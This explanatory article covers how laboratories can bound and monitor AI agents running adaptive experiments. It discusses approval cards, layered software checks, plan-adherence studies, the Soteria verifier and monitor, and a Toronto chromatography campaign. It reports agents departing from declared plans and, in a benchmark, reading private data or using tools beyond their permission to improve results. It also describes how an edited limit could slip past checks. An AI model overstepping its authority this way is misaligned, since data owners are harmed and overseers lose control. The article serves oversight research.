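Comparing a robot program with an approved plan works when the plan fixes every step. In an adaptive experiment, an AI agent studies each result before it picks the next step, so reviewers have no complete list of steps to approve. In the chromatography campaign that Liu and colleagues ran at the University of Toronto, for example, the agent had 28 reaction wells and permission for 20 measurements. Even if it never measured a well twice, it could choose among more than 7 × 10²⁴ sequences. Reviewers could have approved one sequence, but then the agent could not have used early results to choose later wells.

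Reviewers can approve limits instead. These are bounds on the methods, amounts, samples and number of runs, within which later choices need no new approval. A measurement campaign stays within its limits if every measurement uses an approved well, method and volume, and if

*n* ≤ *N*

where *n* is the number of measurements so far and *N* is the approved maximum. Software can test the well, method and volume by looking at a single command. To test *n*, it has to keep count.

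Checking a run against limits catches fewer mistakes than checking it against a list of steps. If a plan includes a control measurement and the program leaves it out, comparing their steps reveals the omission. An agent checked only against limits could skip every control measurement without exceeding a limit.

A laboratory could recover some of that protection by having the agent write a plan and then checking its actions against that plan. This would help only if agents usually follow their plans or if software can force them to.

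### How often agents follow their own plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available language models on simulated household tasks, website tasks and software repairs, none of which involved a laboratory. Each model wrote a plan and then worked through the task one action at a time. The model's instructions included the plan, but nothing forced the model to follow it.

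A rule-based program then matched the steps in each plan to the model's actions. A run passed only if it contained every step the program could score, in the planned order, though extra actions in between were allowed. The pass rate ranged from 12.1% for Gemma-4-26B on software repairs to 67.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one of the two sets of website tasks. Each range in the table covers the three models.

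| Tasks | All plans | Plans with 4–5 steps | Plans with 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0–1% |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 9–13% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 6–21% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 18–52% |

Models did much worse on longer plans, but some decline is expected because each added step is another chance for error. A model with an 80% chance of doing each step in its proper place would complete a 5-step plan in order 33% of the time and a 10-step plan only 11% of the time. The decline therefore doesn't prove that the models forgot their plans partway through. It would still be a problem for laboratories, since even the small plate experiment in PRISM takes 18 commands.

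The exact percentages are uncertain. Two people also scored 100 of the household runs, and their agreement with the program was only 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed with each other about as weakly (0.35), which suggests that it is often unclear whether an action counts as carrying out a step.

Oota and colleagues also built executors, which are programs that give the model one part of its plan at a time. The program decides which part comes next, so the plan's structure is kept. With an executor that splits each task into subgoals, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 84% of the household tasks, compared with 48% when the plan was only in its instructions. But it finished every part of its plan before reaching the limit on actions in only 37% of the tasks. An executor can guarantee the order of the steps, but the run may still end before the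 last ones, which in a laboratory might include turning off a heater.

Departing from a plan is not always a mistake. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs by coding agents under eight versions of their instructions. The standard version told the agent to find a bug, write a test that reproduces it, fix it and test the fix. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy problems. In some cases, following the plan did harm. A model would write a faulty test and keep trying to pass it, though it fixed the same bug when it had no plan and skipped the test.

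All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without it, and repeating it every five steps raised their success rates. However, leaving an important phase out of the plan could do more harm than giving the agent no plan at all. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may follow instructions better.

A laboratory that finds an agent has departed from a plan can't assume the departure was a mistake, because the agent may have had a good reason. But reviewers who approved the original plan have not examined the change, and it may introduce a hazard that the agent did not consider.

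### Whether agents stay within their authority

An agent may also have a reason to exceed its limits if doing so would help with its task. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, created the Authorization Drift Benchmark to measure this. In one example, an agent has to write a follow-up email. The contact record it already has is enough, but a private customer database and a manager's mailbox contain details that would improve the email. The agent has no permission to access either, and no attacker is encouraging it to.

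The benchmark contains 648 tasks of this kind. The boundaries limit which data an agent may read, which tools it may use, what the task covers and how long it may continue. The most capable models in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models, completed at least 90% of the tasks but crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of runs. Three Llama models crossed one in 3% to 17% of runs, but they also completed fewer tasks (27% to 63%), and an agent that does less has fewer chances to cross a boundary.

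Cao and colleagues point out that these rates do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Every task contains tempting shortcuts, and the team kept a task only if agents took one in at least two of eight trial runs. Half of the trial runs used Qwen3.6-35B, which had the highest rate in the main test (61%), so the selection may have inflated its result. Some boundaries also depend on professional norms that the instructions leave unstated, which makes them much less clear than a list of approved wells.

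The shortcuts were usually avoidable, though, since on 86% of the tasks at least one run finished without crossing a boundary. The most common violation was collecting more data than the task needed, often early in the run. In a laboratory, an agent might similarly read another group's results or measure samples outside its project to help interpret its own results.

Making the agent plan first was a poor solution. With a planning framework, Qwen3.6-35B crossed a boundary in 8% of runs instead of 61%, but it failed most tasks, and the share of runs that were both successful and within bounds fell from 37% to about 21%. One small Llama model crossed boundaries more often with the framework than without it.

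A laboratory should therefore not rely on instructions alone to keep an agent within its limits. Software that the agent cannot change has to check each request.

### The approval card and checks in Toronto

Liu and colleagues built such a system around an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them by mass. They wanted to find which oxidant, and how much of it, would produce the most of a particular dye. People prepared the plate by hand, with six oxidant systems, each at four strengths, plus four control wells. The agent then chose which wells to measure. Each measurement, called an injection, used about 0.2 µL of a sample.

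The agent drafts the limits from the researcher's request. They appear in the chat window on an approval card, which the researcher can approve or deny. The card shows the objective, the wells the agent may measure, the method and the maximum number of injections. Software has already checked that the instrument can run the method, so the researcher cannot approve one that would fail immediately. If the researcher approves the card, the agent needs no further permission for individual measurements.

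Software can easily enforce most of these items, for example by checking that a well is on the list. The objective is harder to enforce because software has no simple test of whether the next measurement will help find the best oxidant, so anyone who approves the card is trusting the agent to judge that.

Every request to measure a well goes through a chain of checks:

1. Software on the laboratory's server checks the request against the approved limits. It also confirms that the researcher has enabled the agent and that nobody has pressed the emergency stop.
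2. The record system confirms that the sample exists and belongs to a project the user can access, then creates an entry for the measurement.
3. A service on the instrument's computer reserves the instrument. It checks the method against its own approved list and makes sure there is room in the queue.
4. The software checks the instrument's status right after submission, in case the measurement failed to start.

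The two checks on the method use separate lists, so if one list has a mistake, the other check may still stop a bad method. The description of the system mentions no second copy of the injection limit.

#### Twelve refusals

During the campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
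| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |

Eight of the 12 refused requests were duplicates and three were conflicts over the instrument. Refusing these was useful, since a duplicate could waste an injection, but it had little to do with the approved limits. Only one request was refused because the agent lacked permission, and the agent then posted it in the chat, where the researcher could review it.

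The agent never asked for an unapproved method or exceeded its injection limit. This is encouraging evidence about the agent, but it also means the campaign did not test those checks. A laboratory could test them by deliberately sending bad requests, such as one for a well that is not on the list.

The 2.6% refusal rate covers all 465 calls, including those that read files or analysed data. Refusals were much more common among the agent's attempts to use the instrument, since it submitted only 31 injections that ran.

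The checks mattered most when the agent ran unsupervised. In one stretch of nearly eight and a half hours, the researcher sent no messages while the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The agent identified potassium permanganate as the best oxidant by a wide margin, and a separate analysis of the same data confirmed this. It also flagged two wells where the sample had probably not transferred properly.

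People could still bypass the chain by using the manufacturer's software to run a sample without any approved limits. After the campaign's last injection, the researcher asked the agent to measure two wells again. The instrument's service prevented a conflict by rejecting the request for one of them, because someone was operating the instrument directly through that software.

### When the limit itself changes

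The researcher later raised the limit from 20 injections to 30, and the change went straight into the campaign record instead of through the approval card. The software that checked later requests read its limit from that record.

Suppose the agent had then asked for a 21st injection. The software would have refused the request under the original limit of 20 but allowed it under the edited limit of 30. It would have made no error in either case, because it had only the current limit to check against.

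The agent used 16 injections for wells that had no result yet and four for repeats. If it had needed 11 repeats, the campaign would have reached 27 injections and still matched the record.

The software could catch this kind of change by storing a digest of the approved card and comparing the current card against it before each injection. Changing 20 to 30 would then stop the campaign until the researcher approved the new card, and approval might take one click.

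Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found related faults in three AI-agent products. In 12 published security advisories, an approval did not cover what the agent did. In another five, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on, such as the contents of a script, had changed. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking, when an action takes effect, that a current approval covers exactly that action. A laboratory could apply the same idea to a campaign by tying the approval to one version of the limits.

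#### Eleven earlier injections

The Toronto agent had also submitted 11 injections before the researcher approved the campaign. It sent these one at a time through a separate route, which becomes available when the researcher enables the agent, and they did not count toward the campaign's limit. Including the 20 campaign injections, the agent submitted 31 in total, one more than the raised limit.

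This did not violate the limit, which applied only to the campaign. But a reviewer who saw "20 injections" on the card might reasonably have taken it as the total for the plate. That misunderstanding would hardly matter at 0.2 µL per injection, but it could ruin the experiment if each measurement used up a tenth of a rare sample. The card should therefore state what the limit counts and how many injections the agent has already made.

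### Soteria: rules about order

Even when an experiment has no fixed sequence, some steps have to come before others. In the Toronto experiment, for example, people had to stop the reactions and filter the samples before the agent could measure them. Reviewers can approve these rules about order along with the limits.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces such rules and tests it on airline bookings, retail orders and computer file tasks. An airline might, for example, allow a passenger to cancel within 24 hours of booking, but only if none of the flights has departed. A language model writes a plan that looks up the booking, calculates its age, and cancels it if it is recent enough. The plan contains branches, so it can cover results that are not yet known.

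Before the agent acts, a verifier checks every branch of the plan. In this plan it finds a path that reaches the cancellation without a check for departed flights. It rejects the plan and returns the reason, and the language model tries again. The verifier also checks that every tool call will have valid inputs and that the plan cannot get stuck.

The agent may still depart from a verified plan, so Soteria has a monitor that checks each call just before it happens. The monitor adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and blocks it if the result would break a rule. The agent then receives the remaining steps of its plan, which can help it find another way to continue.

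Runs with Soteria contained no rule violations on 207 tasks, whichever of four language models was used. With other safeguards, at most 93% of runs were free of violations. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best alternative.

The monitor was essential to this result. The verified plans helped the agents finish their work, but when He and colleagues kept the plans and turned off the monitor, there were 12 rule violations on the 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash.

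The perfect score calls for some caution because the monitor enforced the same rules that the team used to count violations. The score shows that the agents could not break those rules, but not that the rules covered everything important. People checked each set of rules by hand, which took a few hours, but they still had to correct some rules and add others while reviewing the results.

Soteria also depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does. In a laboratory, it would need working sensors to confirm those descriptions, as RABIT does for the dispenser's door.

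### How tight the limits should be

Soteria offers a strict mode and a guided mode. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer asks an agent to cancel one booking and look up another. In strict mode, the software blocks the lookup because the agent can take only the next step in its verified plan. In guided mode, the agent can do the lookup because reading a booking breaks no rule.

A chemist would face the same choice if an agent tried to measure a sample of pure solvent after a suspicious result. This is a sensible way to check for contamination, but strict control would prevent it unless it was already in the plan. Guided control would allow it, but would also allow any bad step that the rules didn't forbid.

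Some systems respond differently to different kinds of departure. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a system built for coding agents. LivePlan blocks an agent that tries to submit a fix without testing it, but if the agent spends too long searching, LivePlan offers advice and lets it continue. After a set number of blocks in a row, LivePlan lets a forbidden action through so that the agent does not get stuck. This is reasonable for draft code, which a programmer can discard, but it would be reckless for a reactor.

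Loose limits have the opposite weakness. An agent could measure the same well in 20 consecutive injections and still stay within limits like those in Toronto. The researcher would learn almost nothing about the quality of the campaign from an accurate report that the agent respected its limits.

The limits can also change how an agent works. Liu and colleagues replayed their campaign with a simulated instrument that returned their earlier measurements. When limited to 1 or 2 injections, the agent never found the best well. With 4, it succeeded in two of three campaigns, and with 8 or more it always succeeded. It typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, while a random order would take 14.5 on average.

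When allowed 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in sequence and did not reach the best one until its 21st. This was a single campaign, so it may not be typical, but it suggests that a generous limit can make an agent less selective. On this plate, 8 injections would have been enough to find the best well, and 12 were enough to rank all six oxidant systems every time. Researchers could not have known those numbers beforehand, but they could start with a low limit and raise it if the results justified more.

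Reviewers need to set limits more carefully when the agent chooses reactions as well as measurements. The checks in Toronto controlled access to the instrument and did not assess chemical hazards, which was acceptable because people had already designed and prepared the reactions. Suppose reviewers allow an agent to use 1 to 10 mL of a reagent at 20 to 80°C. They may be thinking of small hot batches and large cool ones, but they have also approved 10 mL at 80°C. With six such ranges, there are 64 combinations of minimum and maximum values, and the reviewers may not have considered most of them.

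A limit that links the quantities, such as a maximum of 40°C for any batch over 5 mL, would be safer. The software also has to track totals. Otherwise an agent limited to 10 mL per addition could add 10 mL to the same vessel three times, and every command would pass.

It makes sense to set tight limits on anything that could injure someone or use up a rare sample, and looser ones on choices that affect only the order of the work. The agent should not make the final decision on either set of limits. In Toronto the agent drafted the limits itself, and a busy researcher could easily approve limits that were wider than necessary.

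Tight limits will need changing more often, but not every change needs the same scrutiny. The Q12 guideline from the ICH, an international council that coordinates rules for medicines, gives an example from drug manufacturing with an approved range of 5 to 200 micrometres. A company has to give regulators only a low-level notice to narrow the range, but a higher-level one to widen it. A laboratory could similarly let a researcher lower an agent's injection limit immediately but require a recorded approval to raise it.
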